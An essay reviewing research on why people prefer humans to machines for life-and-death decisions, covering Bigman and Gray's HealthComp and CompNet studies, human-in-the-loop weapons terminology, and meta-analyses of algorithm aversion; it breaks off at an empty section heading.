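# Why people resist giving machines control over life-and-death decisions, and whether they are right to

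## What the preference for human control is about

Machines can now make some life-and-death decisions, but many people would rather they did not. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, Bigman and Gray told participants about Jason, a child who has just been hit by a car. He is stable but faces permanent paralysis. A new operation can repair his spinal cord, but it has a 5% chance of killing him. There is little time, and the hospital cannot reach his parents. Participants chose who should decide whether to operate: Dr Jones or HealthComp, a computer system that works from statistics. When each had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of participants chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp, but more than a quarter still chose the doctor.

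The human-control preference is the judgement that a human, not a machine, should make life-and-death decisions. It overlaps with what psychologists call algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose or rate a human decision-maker above a machine that performs as well or better. A person can have either one without the other. Someone who wants Dr Jones to decide after reading HealthComp's recommendation may trust the program completely and still want a person to make the final decision. A manager who ignores a good sales forecast because software produced it shows algorithm aversion, though no lives are at stake.

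A machine "decides" when its output determines what happens, with no person choosing in between, whether or not the machine has a mind.

### What people prefer, why, and whether they should

Surveys and experiments can show what people prefer, and psychology can help explain why. People may, for instance, expect the machine to make mistakes or doubt that it understands what a death means. But surveys cannot settle whether the preference is justified, because that is a moral question.

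These questions are easy to confuse. Majorities can be mistaken, so a poll showing that most people object to machine control does not by itself establish that it is wrong. People can also reach a correct conclusion for a poor reason, so even if they object only because computers have no feelings, that alone does not justify dismissing the objection as prejudice.

Still, governments and designers should take public opinion into account, for at least two reasons. First, the Martens Clause in the law of war appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that weapons acting without human control would probably breach it. If so, public opinion is part of the legal case whatever philosophers conclude. Second, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) points out that self-driving cars can reduce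 road deaths only if people agree to use them. Even a mistaken preference can therefore lead to avoidable deaths, and designers who ignore it may fail to prevent them.

Bonnefon and colleagues discuss a proposal for deciding how much weight public opinion should get by comparing it with expert opinion. Where experts agree on what a machine should do and the public is divided, policymakers should follow the experts and explain why. Where experts are divided by reasonable moral disagreement, a public consensus may break the tie, provided that researchers have checked that it does not rest on prejudice. The hard case is when experts agree on one answer and the public agrees on another. The proposal concerns how machines should behave, but it applies fairly naturally to whether they should be deciding at all. A problem in both cases is that experts can have a stake in the answer. People in the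 self-driving industry favour saving passengers more strongly than the general population does, and Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that a sense of duty to customers could explain this.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human control comes in degrees, and the usual vocabulary for them comes from weapons.

With a human *in the loop*, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if a person approves. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, worked this way when Human Rights Watch described it in 2012. Radar detected a rocket, the system sent an operator a recommended response within a split second, and the interceptor launched only on the operator's command. American military policy defines the category slightly differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it covers weapons that attack only targets a human operator has selected,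 including "fire and forget" missiles, which find their own way to the target.

With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships have carried since 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) fact file, it can autonomously search for, evaluate, track and engage a threat, then assess whether the threat has been destroyed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that militaries have for years run ship guns of this type under an operator who can cancel or suspend an attack.

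When a human is *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. The simplest example is a landmine, which needs no computer. Once a soldier has armed it and left, a footstep or a passing vehicle sets it off.

These terms describe how a system is set up, but a person's actual control may be much weaker. According to ICRC (2019), an operator on the loop needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a physical or communications link through which to do it. Time is often the first of these to run short. The military analyst Peter W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that operators had half a second to override the land-based version of the Phalanx, which the United States first sent to Iraq in 2005. He added that few operators were willing to challenge what they took to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch therefore classes a weapon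 as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that it is effectively absent. An Iron Dome operator who must approve a launch almost instantly may also have little real control.

Some machines can also switch from one form of control to another. In 2010, South Korea tested a sentry gun, the SGR-1, along its border with the North. The gun needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

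### Authority that machines already hold

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to treaty negotiators, describes making life-and-death determinations as a power previously reserved for humans. That description is hard to reconcile with devices that have existed for decades, such as mines, ship guns and implantable defibrillators. Doctors implant defibrillators in patients at risk of sudden cardiac arrest. The device monitors the heartbeat continuously and delivers a shock, without anyone approving it, when the rhythm crosses limits that a clinician has programmed. It sometimes shocks a heart that did not need it.

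Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The ICRC and American policy both define an autonomous weapon, in essence, as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. The ICRC finds that such weapons are already in use and calls mines "unsophisticated" examples, while the American directive exempts mines from its rules. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, because it classed the Phalanx as *automatic*. It borrowed that distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls a robot automatic if it runs through a programmed sequence in a structured environment, and autonomous if it copes with open, unstructured surroundings. Mines fit this distinction badly because they are among the simplest machines but lie in open fields where anyone may walk.

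People do decide something when they lay a mine or program a gun, which is a better defence of the claim that humans have kept the power to themselves. But they decide only on a rule, which is to fire at whatever meets a certain description, and the machine applies it to each case. The ICRC stresses that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where. People are reluctant to let a machine apply the rule to the case, which is also what HealthComp would do for Jason.

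Four differences seem relevant to why some of these delegations trouble people so much more than others. They are easier to see if we compare the existing devices with HealthComp and CompNet. CompNet, a fictional computer in another of Bigman and Gray's stories, fires a missile at a suspected terrorist in a crowded suburb.

| Case | What is at stake | What triggers it | Consent | Could a person decide in time? |
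|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Rescue, with a risk of needless shocks | Fixed limits on heart rhythm | The patient agreed beforehand | No |
| Ship gun in automatic mode | Destroying missiles and aircraft to protect a crew | Fixed criteria for radar tracks | None from anyone aboard a target | Only to stop it, within seconds |
| Landmine | Killing or maiming | Weight or contact | None | No, nobody is watching |
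| HealthComp | Rescue, with a 5% risk of death | A statistical estimate about one patient | None, the parents are out of reach | Yes |
| CompNet | Killing a suspect, with a risk to bystanders | A match to a description and a judgement about bystanders | None | Yes |

The preference for human control seems to be partly about killing. According to a passage quoted in the ICRC's position on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2021), the ethical concerns are heightened when the targets are people. Ship guns, by contrast, fire mainly at missiles, although the Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small boats with crews aboard. But killing cannot be the only concern, because people still prefer the doctor to HealthComp when the aim is to save a child.

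Part of the objection may be to machines exercising judgement. Instruments can detect whether an object is closing on a ship at missile speed, but whether a man running towards a checkpoint is attacking or terrified depends on his intentions, which Human Rights Watch argues a robot could not understand. Judgement does not explain the objection to landmines, however, because they follow the most rigid rule in the table. The ICRC recounts how states moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to prohibiting them outright because of their indiscriminate effects. How well a fixed rule works depends on where it is used. Very few harmless objects fly at a warship at missile speed, but farmers and children walk across fields. Military practice reflects this, as the ICRC reports that most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out.

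Consent helps to explain why defibrillators are uncontroversial. But it does not distinguish the ship gun from the mine, and it cannot explain the reaction to HealthComp, because Jason's parents have not consented to the doctor's decision any more than to the program's.

The last factor is time, which affects what the alternative to a machine's decision is. If a heart has stopped pumping or a missile is seconds away, the alternative is usually no decision at all, whereas Dr Jones is in the room and can decide. People seem to accept delegation most easily when the machine follows a narrow rule, in a setting that suits the rule, on a task too fast for any human. Five cases can only suggest this. The argument from speed also has an uncomfortable consequence, because as weapons get faster, humans will be unable to make more of the decisions in time.

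### Two meanings of "the machine does better"

HealthComp's 95% success rate is measured by a standard that everybody in the story accepts. Much of the evidence for machines is of this type. A laboratory can check whether a program that looks for skin cancer is right about each mole. Crashes per million kilometres are harder to compare fairly, but people agree that fewer is better. Bonnefon and colleagues cite several policy reports in which the minimum requirement for letting self-driving cars on the road is that they are provably safer than the average human driver.

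Other decisions, such as those in kidney exchange, have no agreed standard to score against. Many people who need a kidney have a willing relative whose kidney does not match. Exchange programmes put these pairs into a database, and an algorithm searches for swaps between two pairs, three pairs or longer chains, so that as many patients as possible find a compatible donor. If the aim were only to maximise transplants, anyone could check whether the algorithm beats a human coordinator. But the algorithm also follows a priority scheme that balances the patient's age, the time already spent waiting, the distance to the transplant centre and the odds of finding a donor elsewhere. Suppose it places a patient of 30 ahead of one of 60 who has waited two years longer. No error rate can show that this was the better choice, because people disagree about what would count as an error. A machine may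 well apply the weights more consistently than a committee would, but somebody has to set them first.

Many real decisions mix the two. A self-driving car may reduce crashes overall, but when it moves left or right within its lane, it shifts risk between a cyclist on one side, a lorry driver on the other and its own passengers. A German national ethics committee could not agree whether such a car should put its passengers or other road users first. Even a count of mistakes can hide such a dispute. When the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will be rearrested, it found that the program was wrong as often for black defendants as for white ones, but that its mistakes more often harmed black defendants and more often favoured white ones. Whether the program did better than a judge then depends partly on how much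 weight each type of mistake should get.

Someone who turns down a more accurate cancer test owes some explanation, because they are accepting worse results by a standard they probably share. But a person can object to a program ranking kidney patients without being wrong about its accuracy. Bonnefon and colleagues mention the argument that even these choices should be delegated, because tragic decisions hurt the people who make them and expose them to blame whatever they choose, while a machine does not suffer. Delegating for that reason would help the people who would otherwise have to decide, but it would not make the decisions any better for the patients.

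### Four views on whether the preference is justified

Arguments about whether people *should* want a human to decide fall into four main views, which differ on what a human decision is for. Some are compatible, and someone could consistently hold one view about surgery and another about war. Two of them stem from worries about the loss of human dignity and the diffusion of moral responsibility, which the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) names as possible grounds for ruling out weapons that target people.

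On the outcome view, the decision should go to whichever human or machine would cause the least wrongful harm. On the dignity view, being killed on a machine's decision wrongs the victim, however accurate the machine is. On the accountability view, there must be a person who can answer for any decision to kill or let someone die. On the precaution view, humans should keep control because it protects against failures that don't show up in a machine's average performance.

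## How strong the aversion is and when it gives way

The four views disagree about a preference that many people hold. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments with invented cases. The nine studies that Bigman and Gray published in 2018 are among the best known, and they include Jason's operation and CompNet's missile strike. The participants were Americans and Canadians on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments.

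### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

In the first six studies, each participant read about only one decider, either a human or a machine. Participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether it was appropriate for that decider to make the decision, whether it should be the one to do so, and whether someone should forbid it from doing so. Bigman and Gray reversed the last rating and combined the three into a permissibility score. They define aversion as the gap between the human's score and the machine's.

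| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices on the road, no outcome given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole, no outcome given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Surgery, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Same strike, compassion not mentioned | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Surgery, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

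The last column gives Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so most of these gaps are large.

Some of these comparisons are also slightly biased toward the human. Everybody is used to human drivers, and it would be odd to tell a researcher that a driver should not make the decisions that come up while driving. The parole study compared a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives with a government supercomputer. Participants also read that parole depends on remorse and on the emotional testimony of victims, so they could have preferred the committee simply because it looked better qualified.

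The first surgery and drone stories had a similar problem. They described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as having a great capacity for it, which is close to telling participants whom to prefer. Bigman and Gray therefore reran the drone study without those descriptions, and the gap shrank only slightly, from 1.28 points to 1.12.

People might also rate the machine lower because they expect it to make worse decisions. The surgery and drone stories were meant to control for this by having the human and the machine make the same decision with the same result. When the operation succeeded and Jason regained control of his body, the doctor still scored 0.72 points higher than HealthComp. In another drone study, half the participants read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to civilians. The good outcome raised the average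 score from 2.37 to 3.08 but did not significantly narrow the gap between CompNet and the human officer, Colonel Jones.

So people are not just reacting to machines that fail. But the outcome of one case doesn't show how reliable the decider is. A participant who reads that Jason recovered may think that HealthComp got lucky. To rule that out, participants need to know how often each decider succeeds, and none of these six studies gave them this information.

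### How much a missing mind explains

Bigman and Gray suspected that people object to machines deciding because machines seem to lack a complete mind. Psychologists divide mind perception, or how far people see something as having a mind, into agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel, for example, pain or fear). In all but the driving study, participants rated the decider on both. Those in the first surgery study credited the computer, HealthComp, with some ability to think but almost no ability to feel. It scored 2.31 out of 5 for agency against the doctor's 4.10, and 1.12 for experience against his 3.96.

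The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the permissibility gap was due to ratings of mind, and how much would remain between a human and a machine with the same ratings. For parole, the gap fell from about 1.6 points to about 0.6. For the drone strikes with good and bad outcomes, it fell from 1.6 to about 0.4. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. In the other surgery and drone studies, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

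Agency and experience both contributed in all of these studies except the one in which Jason recovers, where only agency did. That is a little surprising if people want a decider who can feel for the child.

These results are weaker evidence about causes than they look. The permissibility and mind ratings came from the same questionnaire, so some participants may have rated HealthComp's mind lower because they disliked it. Almost everyone also gave the machines close to the lowest possible score for experience, so "has no feelings" and "is a machine" were nearly the same variable and are hard to separate with any statistical method.

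A better test is to change how much mind the decider seems to have and see whether permissibility changes too. Bigman and Gray played some participants a recording of HealthComp in which an expressionless computer voice described itself as devoid of emotions, while others heard an expressive voice that claimed to have them. The expressive voice raised HealthComp's experience score from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not statistically significant. Bigman and Gray suggest that two effects cancelled out, because a machine that seems to feel can also be unnerving. They may be right, but 1.95 is still a low score, so the recording may not have convinced enough people.

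The same test worked better with a human decider. Nearly 500 people read about Colonel Jones deciding on a risky drone strike, in versions that described him as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. They rated it more permissible for him to decide when he was high in agency (3.27, versus 2.71 for low) or high in experience (3.24, versus 2.76). People seem to care whether a decider can think and feel, even when the decider is human. But each difference was only about half a point, roughly a third of the gap between the colonel and CompNet in the earlier study.

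### Advice, and a machine that does better

Much of the resistance disappears if the machine only advises. Bigman and Gray gave 100 people three options for who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones advised by HealthComp. So 96 wanted the doctor to decide, but two-thirds of them wanted him to have the machine's advice. It is harder to tell why the other 32 rejected even advice, because nobody had told them whether HealthComp's advice was any good.

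The last study did give participants success rates, in two ways. In one version, participants saw both deciders and picked one. The share choosing HealthComp rose from 7% to 72% once it had a 95% success rate against the doctor's 75%. A success meant a decision with a good outcome, so people who saw those rates were choosing between 5 and 25 failures in every 100 cases. The 28% who chose Dr Jones accepted 20 more failures in every 100 cases to keep a human in charge.

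In the other version, 482 different people each rated how permissible it was for a single decider to make the decision. They all read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and then read about either HealthComp or Dr Jones, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. This time the higher success rate made no significant difference to the ratings. HealthComp averaged 2.49 across the two rates and the doctor averaged 2.94. HealthComp with a 95% rate scored 2.63, below the 2.94 of a doctor with a 75% rate, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

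Bigman and Gray explain the contrast by how easy the success rates are to compare. A 95% success rate means little by itself but becomes meaningful when participants have to choose between it and 75%. This is probably part of the answer. But people in the separate version had also read the 75% average, so they could compare HealthComp with that. A better record did not significantly raise Dr Jones's ratings either. If people find a doctor who succeeds 95% of the time no more acceptable than an average one, the rating scale must be measuring something other than accuracy. My best guess is that people took "is it appropriate for this decider to decide?" as a question about roles, and even an average doctor has the role of a doctor.

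The two versions also differed in that one asked participants to rate HealthComp and the other asked them to choose between it and a doctor. A participant who was uncomfortable with HealthComp could rate it 2 out of 5 and still choose it over a doctor who fails five times as often.

Both measurements correspond to real situations. A hospital buying a system, or a regulator with trial results, compares the options side by side. A patient usually meets only the person or machine the hospital has chosen, and reacts to that one alone. So a machine could come out ahead in the comparison and still meet a good deal of resistance once it is in use.

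In the earlier surgery stories, the doctor's lead was 0.90 points when Jason died and 0.72 when he recovered. It was only 0.45 when participants knew the success rates. This suggests that some of the original gap came from people assuming that HealthComp would do worse, though the comparison is rough because these were different groups of people.

Bigman and Gray acknowledge several limits. They did not test people outside North America, and they mention Japan as a place where familiarity with robots might make a difference. Participants judged strangers' emergencies, and they might answer differently about their own child. The studies also predate widely used chatbots, so few participants can have talked with a capable AI system. Finally, the studies included no morally neutral decisions for comparison, so they cannot show whether people object to machines making *moral* decisions or any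 decisions at all.

### What hundreds of other results add

Two teams have since published meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies on a common scale. Both cover mostly everyday tasks, so they help show whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions.

Earlier results seemed to contradict each other. As MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) recounts, an influential 2015 paper found that people forgive AI's mistakes less readily than human ones, while another from 2019 found that people preferred advice from AI. Qin and colleagues' *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile these findings using 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and do not think the task requires attention to the individual. When both conditions held, people leaned towards AI, with an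 average effect size (*d*) of 0.27. Otherwise they leaned towards humans, at −0.50.

According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating when an artist made a painting. They are reluctant to rely on it to diagnose skin cancer, although it does at least as well as people, because they want someone to treat them as an individual. Meeting only one of the two conditions, a capable AI or an impersonal task, seems to make people little more willing to rely on AI. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, which repeats the analysis without eight extreme results, the average preference for AI on personal tasks was −0.43 when the AI was capable and −0.36 when it was less capable.

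If this is right, machines will have difficulty winning acceptance in medicine however accurate they become. But Jason's case does not fit this explanation well. Whether to operate on a particular child looks like a personal decision, yet 72% of participants gave it to HealthComp when they could see how much better it performed. People may be willing to give up individual attention for accuracy if the gain is large and obvious. The meta-analysis could easily miss this, because its capability scores are coders' impressions of how good AI is at each type of task.

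The team also tested whether emotion could explain the same pattern. Thirteen coders rated how much each task involved emotions and how much it involved logical reasoning. When these ratings replaced one or both of the original conditions, they did not significantly predict when people would prefer AI. For emotional tasks at which AI seemed capable, the average was 0.18, with an uncertainty range that included zero. This makes it harder to argue that people reject machines wherever feelings are involved. However, all the studies date from 2000 to 2022, and some of the team's tests suggested that selective publication may have affected the results for personal tasks.

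Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found a weaker aversion. Across 440 results from 76,142 people the average *d* was −0.21. On a five-point scale like Bigman and Gray's, that would be roughly a quarter of a point. But the average hides enormous variation. The team's posted results, *Descriptive Statistics*, put the range in which a new result would probably fall at −1.20 to 0.78, which runs from strong aversion to a strong preference for AI. Some of the variation depends on what the researchers compared:

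| Comparison | Number of results | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | 102 | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | 35 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| AI has extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| The human is an expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| The human is not an expert | 83 | 0.01 (not significant) |

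The figures for autonomy are consistent with Bigman and Gray's advisory study, since people hardly object to AI that leaves most of the decision to someone else. The figures for expertise suggest that people often want a *qualified* human. Dr Jones is a doctor and Colonel Jones is an officer, and people might have rated HealthComp much more favourably if the alternative had been someone with no medical training.

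A strict test of algorithm aversion requires an AI that performs at least as well as the human. Only 137 of the 440 results come from such comparisons, and 275 have no classification of relative performance. When people in those 275 cases preferred the human, they may have been making a sensible guess about who was better.

### Whether the way researchers ask creates the effect

Zehnle and colleagues argue that resistance to AI is "often an artifact of how researchers study it". They report that resistance shrinks as experiments become more like real life.

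Their detailed results support this only in part. The clearest difference is that studies averaged −0.38 when the same people judged both the human and the AI, and −0.19 when different people judged each. Qin and colleagues found the same pattern. Bigman and Gray's participants, however, were much kinder to the machine when they saw both deciders. A plausible explanation is that comparison magnifies whatever difference people can see. They favour the human more when the only visible difference is that one decider is human, but if they also see 95% against 75%, they notice that instead.

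The other features that make a study realistic made less difference. *Descriptive Statistics* found slightly weaker aversion when participants had a real incentive (−0.16 against −0.22) or when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), but neither difference was significant. Aversion was, if anything, slightly stronger in field settings, though only 21 of the 440 results came from the field, so there is not much evidence either way. Qin and colleagues found that people were more favourable to AI in their attitudes than in their behaviour. If aversion existed only in questionnaires, one would expect the opposite. Study design seems to change the size of the effect, but it doesn't seem to create all of it.

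The teams also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found people more favourable to physical robots than to disembodied algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found robots the least popular kind of AI by far, at −0.83, though that figure comes from only 13 results. The existing evidence does not settle the question, which matters for cars and weapons because they are machines with bodies.

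Aversion seems to be fading. In the posted results, it averaged −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards, although the newest publications in the sample are from 2023. Judgements of AI's competence and performance have come closest to neutral, at 0.02, so people no longer rate it below humans on average. Their feelings about it (−0.17) and their behaviour towards it (−0.19) remain slightly negative. Some people may now accept that a machine is as good as a person and still not want to use it.

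### Whether higher stakes make it stronger

The evidence that people resist machines more when lives are at stake is weaker than one might expect. *Descriptive Statistics* gives an average of −0.28 for tasks with serious consequences and −0.17 for tasks with minor ones, a difference that could well be chance (*p* = .11).

The breakdown by field is not much clearer. Aversion was strong in transport (−0.80) and in law and public safety (−0.45), but the transport figure is based on seven results. Healthcare averaged −0.19, a slightly weaker aversion than the overall average and close to the −0.18 for entertainment and lifestyle. There is no separate category for weapons.

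Bigman and Gray's first six studies found gaps of 0.62 to 1.61, all more than twice the average of 0.28 for tasks with serious consequences. The stakes may not be the only reason, because the studies' stories also gave the machine full authority, mostly compared it with a human expert and did not mention how often it was right. In the meta-analysis, aversion is stronger when a machine has full authority or is compared with a human expert, even when nobody's life is in danger. To measure the effect of the stakes alone, researchers would have to change only what people stand to lose and keep the decider, its authority and its success rate the same.

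### When the decision is one's own

Most of these participants were judging decisions they did not have to make, and people may judge differently when the decision is theirs. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a real moral choice and let them hand it to someone or something else.

Participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both reduce the risk of death among young children, and the researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision. For some the delegate was an AI, and for others it was another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them. Anyone who delegated would never learn which donation went ahead.

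Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI. In the first experiment, some participants had to decide which donation to "destroy" instead of which to give, a change meant to make the dilemma harsher. The AI was still the more popular delegate. This is some evidence against the idea that people always turn to humans as a moral choice gets more painful, although a donation that lowers the risk of death is very different from an operation that may kill a child.

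Hüholt and Szech think people were partly trying to get rid of responsibility. In the second experiment, participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. They seem to have talked themselves into trusting the machine because they wanted to use it. This resembles the argument that machines should make tragic choices because such choices hurt the people who make them, although these participants didn't need to be persuaded to delegate.

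The experiment does not overturn Bigman and Gray's findings. The human delegate was another participant with no special knowledge, and people in the meta-analysis did not prefer non-expert humans to AI. Participants might have trusted a doctor or an aid worker more. They were also choosing whether to give away their own decision, whereas Jason's case is about who should have authority over somebody else's.

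Other work suggests that people's role in a decision affects whether they want AI to make it. Hüholt and Szech describe an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider about fictional layoffs, in which people deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than people deciding for others, while those affected by the decision tended to prefer a human. If medicine works the same way, doctors may be more willing than their patients to hand a terrible decision to a machine.

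## Psychological explanations and whether they discredit the preference

In some of Bigman and Gray's studies, people still preferred the human after the researchers had controlled for how much mind people attributed to each decider, so something else probably contributes. Psychologists and economists have proposed several other causes, but they tested many of them on forecasts, investments and quizzes, where nobody could die, so applying the results to surgery or war involves some guesswork. The causes also bear on whether the preference is justified. If people want a doctor to decide only because they overestimate how well doctors do, their preference seems to deserve less weight than if they had the facts right.

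### How trust falls after a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people forgive a human's errors more readily than a machine's. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how well real former students had done, using data such as test scores and essay quality. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. In a practice round covering 15 former students, some participants learned how far off their own predictions were, some learned how far off the model's were, and some learned both. A fourth group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

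The model did better than the humans in all five studies. Human errors were 15–29% larger in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in a task that involved ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of practice results, 83% saw the model do better. Even so, people who had seen the model's results chose it significantly less often than people who had not, but seeing the human's errors did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants' confidence in themselves averaged 2.70 if they had not seen their own results and 2.47 if they had, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

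Part of the reason may be that people expect too much of the model. In the largest study, participants without practice expected it to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. But they also expected to place about 17 themselves and placed 2, so disappointment alone should have lowered their confidence in themselves too. Participants also thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If so, a human error matters less, because the human may not repeat it. That belief is reasonable in general but seems to have been wrong here, since the average human error in the first study was about 27 percentiles both in practice and in the round that counted.

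People do pay some attention to the size of the errors. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* reports experiments, also using statistical forecasts, in which the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller or the human's got larger.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe a similar double standard for mistakes that can do serious harm. A representative sample of Germans thought that human experts are wrong in 20–30% of their predictions about reoffending or loan default, though the true rate is probably higher. The same people wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. In the United States, the median driver claimed to be in the top quarter of drivers and demanded that self-driving cars be far safer than human drivers are. People also judge a crash caused by a self-driving car as more severe and less acceptable than a comparable crash caused by a human driver.

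### A small say in the answer

People are much more willing to use a machine if they can change what it produces. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 participants predicted high school students' scores on a maths test and could use a model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles.

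In a study with 816 participants, the researchers then reduced how much people could change the model's predictions. With a limit of either 10 or 5 percentiles, 71% chose the model, and with a limit of 2, 68% did, compared with 47% when nobody could change anything. Most people did not use all the control they had, and those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the predictions by 1.33 on average.

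A change of 2 percentiles can't much improve a prediction that is off by 17.5, so these participants can't have wanted control mainly to correct serious errors. They may have wanted to feel that the answer was partly theirs, or they may not have considered how little 2 percentiles would achieve.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found much the same when 280 people predicted demand for rental bikes. About 51% used a fixed model and 74% used one they could adjust. The researchers also showed some participants how the model used each piece of information, such as temperature and time of day. This made little difference to whether people chose it (64% against 60%, not statistically significant). A study of this size could have missed a small effect, but letting people adjust the model's answer clearly did more than explaining it.

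An organisation could take advantage of this by giving people a control that hardly affects the outcome. People might accept a machine because a human can override it, without asking whether that human would notice when to step in or could do so in time.

### Paying to keep a decision

Economists have asked whether people value making decisions for its own sake or only for what they gain by it. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, had participants bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. The researchers separately asked participants to estimate the chance of each. If participants had cared only about money and acted on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. They did so in 64.9%, and the average participant was willing to give up 8–15% of expected earnings to stay in control.

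Researchers can separate a wish for control from overconfidence by asking participants for estimates. According to an earlier draft of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to choose control than they would have been if they had accurate beliefs and wanted only to maximise their earnings. Overconfidence explained some of that difference, but 34% of it could be explained only by a preference for control.

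How much people value control seems to depend on the decision. Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, asked people to choose either a human expert or an algorithm to invest money for them. Each offered a return of 3% or 21%, and each either gave the participant the final say or did not. The returns accounted for 20–26% of the variation in people's preferences and the final say for only 1–2%. When participants had a real £1 to invest, the final say made no significant difference.

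In another experiment, about choosing someone to date, the final say accounted for 13–15% of the variation, more than the 8–10% due to whether the match was 75% or 95% accurate. Perhaps people guard their control more closely when the decision is personal. But control may also have looked less important in the investing experiments because a return of 21% instead of 3% seemed a bigger improvement than 95% accuracy instead of 75%.

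### One's own control and a stranger's

Wanting to control one's own life is different from wanting a human to decide. In the quiz experiment, people paid to avoid depending on a partner even though the partner was human. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites evidence that people prefer to decide for themselves rather than have another person decide, and that they dislike others affecting what they earn. Someone who wants to control their own life has as much reason to resent a human stranger's decision as a machine's.

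It therefore cannot explain why people prefer Dr Jones to HealthComp. Jason gains no control if the doctor decides, his parents cannot be reached, and the participants who favour the doctor don't know the family. Similarly, the people living near CompNet's target would have no more say if a colonel made the decision instead.

Some experiments do show a preference for a human stranger. In the fourth study in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 354 people to choose between the model and an earlier participant they had never met. Seeing the model's errors still made people less willing to choose it, so they were not just defending their own judgement. But overall they chose the model more often than people in the first study, who chose between the model and themselves. The comparison is rough because these were separate experiments, but it suggests that some algorithm aversion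 is attachment to one's own opinion.

The dating experiment allows a more direct comparison. Schaap and Bosse used a scale from 1 (definitely the human expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). When neither gave participants a final say, the average was 3.11, a slight preference for the human. When only the algorithm gave them a final say, the average rose to 5.55. Having the final say mattered more to them than having a human matchmaker. In the two investing experiments, people showed no significant overall preference for the human.

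To explain why people want some human to decide, psychologists need to find something that people think a stranger offers and a machine doesn't.

### What a stranger might offer

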